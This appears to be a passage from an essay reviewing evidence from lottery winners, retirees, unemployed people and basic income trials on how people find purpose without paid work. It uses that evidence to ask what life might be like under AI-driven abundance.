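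What lottery winners do depends on how much they win. The Christian Science Monitor's *Powerball numbers* reports that 63 per cent of 185 winners in Iowa and Ohio kept working full time at the same company. Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, found that winners of large amounts were less likely to quit if work was central to their lives. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, found that fewer than 12 per cent of winners in Sweden quit. About 24 per cent took unpaid leave, 16 per cent cut their hours and 62 per cent made none of these changes.

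Many of these people had not won enough to live on. In an older survey of American winners, nobody who won less than $50,000 stopped working, but a quarter of those who won $1 million or more did. British winners seem more willing to quit. In research for the National Lottery on about 3,000 people who had become millionaires, reported by The Independent, 59 per cent gave up work straight away and 19 per cent carried on. So the two-thirds who tell pollsters they would keep working probably overestimate their attachment to their jobs.

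Stopping work or cutting their hours doesn't seem to make lottery winners unhappy. Swedish studies are the most reliable here because chance decides who wins, so researchers can compare winners with otherwise similar players. J-PAL's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Labor Supply?* summarises a study of 249,278 people, which found that both winners and their spouses worked less. Stockholm University's *Winning the lottery* describes another, a survey of almost 5,000 players. Winning made people more satisfied with their lives many years later, but the effect on their happiness was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers think winners were more satisfied mainly because of financial security, but that shorter hours may also have helped. Satisfaction is different from meaning, though, and Stevenson's surveys showed that the two can move in opposite directions.

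### Retirement and basic income

In *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life*, Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans (2021) followed about 8,000 older Americans. They used the ages at which people qualify for a pension to separate the effect of retiring from the reasons people retire. On average, sense of purpose rose after retirement, particularly among poorer people who had left jobs they disliked. This is the most encouraging result for people who expect to live well without work. O'Neill and colleagues also offer retirees as a model, arguing that people whose identity no longer depends on a job turn to community, care, learning, nature and civic life.

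Retirees can look back on decades of work and feel they have earned their rest. A 25-year-old in a world without jobs would not have that advantage.

Trials of a basic income include younger people. In the largest recent American one, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes 1,000 dollars a month for three years and compared them with 2,000 people who got 50 dollars a month. The first group worked about 1.3 hours a week less, and the share who had or were looking for a job was 2 percentage points lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. In a German trial that ended in 2024, 122 people received 1,200 euros a month for three years. They kept working about 40 hours a week on average and became more satisfied with their lives.

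Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month in 2017 and 2018, whether or not they found a job. They worked slightly more than a comparison group of other unemployed people, and in a survey they rated their life satisfaction at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 for the comparison group. However, fewer than a third of the recipients answered the survey, as did an even smaller share of the comparison group.

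None of these payments was enough to live on comfortably for good. It would be unwise to give up a career for money that will stop in three years, so we can learn from the trials how people use temporary payments, but very little about what they would do with lifelong security. Many people may not want security in the form of payments anyway. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* reports a poll in which Americans said they would rather have the government guarantee jobs than pay a basic income if AI put people out of work.

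### Whether people have to learn how to be free

*What Will We Do?*, a 2026 essay on preparing for the end of labour, draws a gloomier conclusion from how people spend their time now. It considers whether people without jobs might make art, look after each other, study and contemplate, or play games. It argues that none of these will come naturally to most people, because the ability to do them seriously takes years to develop and people mostly acquire it when young.

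More than half of American adults do something artistic, but only 2 per cent centre their lives on it. The share of adults who had read a book for pleasure in the previous year fell from 61 per cent in 1992 to 48.5 per cent in 2022, and the typical reader finishes two books a year. According to one long-term study, attitudes formed by late adolescence explained a third of the differences in how much adults read forty years later. In 2023, 14 per cent of American 13-year-olds read for fun almost every day, half the share in 2012. One author concludes that free time makes readers read more but does not turn other people into readers, and that schools should prepare children for a life without jobs before it is too late.

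Marienthal's neglected library fits this argument, as does Hsee's experiment, in which students sat idle unless they had some small reason to walk. But the American figures come from people who are mostly busy, and a nurse who is too tired to paint after a shift might well paint if she had no shifts. A third of the differences in adult reading is a lot, but it leaves two-thirds to be explained by what happens later. Some of that third may also reflect temperament or family background, which better schools would not change.

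The essay treats the drive to make art as a stable trait that some people have and others lack, which free time "cannot install". If that is true, early lessons may not install it either. The author partly accepts this and suggests that different people need different communities with high standards, such as choirs, sports leagues, craft guilds and volunteer fire departments. One reader asked, "What if I don't want to be excellent?" and added that some people find meaning in ordinary things. The reader also thought the essay was unfair to schools, which already run sports teams and teach social skills. The author runs an institute that teaches young people through Socratic discussion, and admits that nobody yet knows how to provide such teaching for billions of people.

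The essay's argument about games is also weak. According to the essay, games cannot replace work because nothing outside them depends on the result, whereas a warehouse manager's logistics affect other people's livelihoods. But under full automation, no one's livelihood would depend on a choir or a guild either. The argument is incomplete without another reason why choirs would be worth joining, such as the friendships or the music, and that reason would probably apply to some games as well.

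Even if only half of this is right, activities would differ in what they require of people and what people get from them. Anyone can start counting grass this afternoon, but enjoying a string quartet as a player takes years of practice. That alone doesn't make the quartet more meaningful, because someone who thinks all activities are equally meaningful can say that it is merely harder to get into. But then it would be hard to explain why children should spend years learning the violin when they could start something equally meaningful at once.

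Telling people where to find meaning is also dangerous. The essay cites the Soviet worker and the Protestant calling as cases where a society corrupted an activity by making it the official answer. If a government announced that caring for others was the purpose of life, some people would do it resentfully because they had nothing else to do, and the people in their care would notice.

### Free time in a world that still needs work

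The groups in these studies have different things in common with people under AI-driven abundance.

| Group | Secure income without working | Respectable not to work | Most friends are free too | Nobody's work is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed people | No | No | Rarely | No |
| Lottery winners | If the prize is large | Yes | No | No |
| Retired people | Usually | Yes | Often | No |
| Recipients in basic income trials | Partly, for a few years | No | No | No |
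| Eighteenth-century aristocrats | Usually | Yes | Yes | No |
| People under AI-driven abundance | Yes | Presumably | Yes | Yes |

The aristocrats come closest, since, as Collier points out, nobody in their circles saw work as a source of meaning. But they could live like that only because servants and tenants worked for them. The other groups also live among people whose work is still needed, which affects them in ways that are easy to miss.

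People who don't need to work can find other ways to be useful. A retired teacher may look after her grandchildren so that her daughter can work, and a lottery winner may drive patients to hospital. Studies that find more purpose after retirement can't show whether people can do without being needed, because many retirees may simply be needed by different people. If a robot looked after the grandchildren and self-driving cars took the patients to hospital, the same people might report less purpose, or they might find that they had mostly enjoyed the company.

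A winner who gets bored can usually go back to work, and some of the pleasure of free time may come from knowing this.

If a whole society stopped working, the effects could be better than these studies suggest, because nobody would feel like a failure for not having a job and friends would be free on weekdays. But they could also be worse, because people who stop working now can still rely on institutions that others keep going, such as clubs that meet after work and newspapers that report on what other people do.

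Researchers could learn a little more from retired people by asking how meaningful each of their activities is and who would miss it if they stopped. If retirees who mostly garden for themselves and play bridge reported as much purpose as those who look after grandchildren, that would be evidence that people can live well without being needed. But these retirees would have spent decades in jobs, so the result might not apply to people who never had to work.
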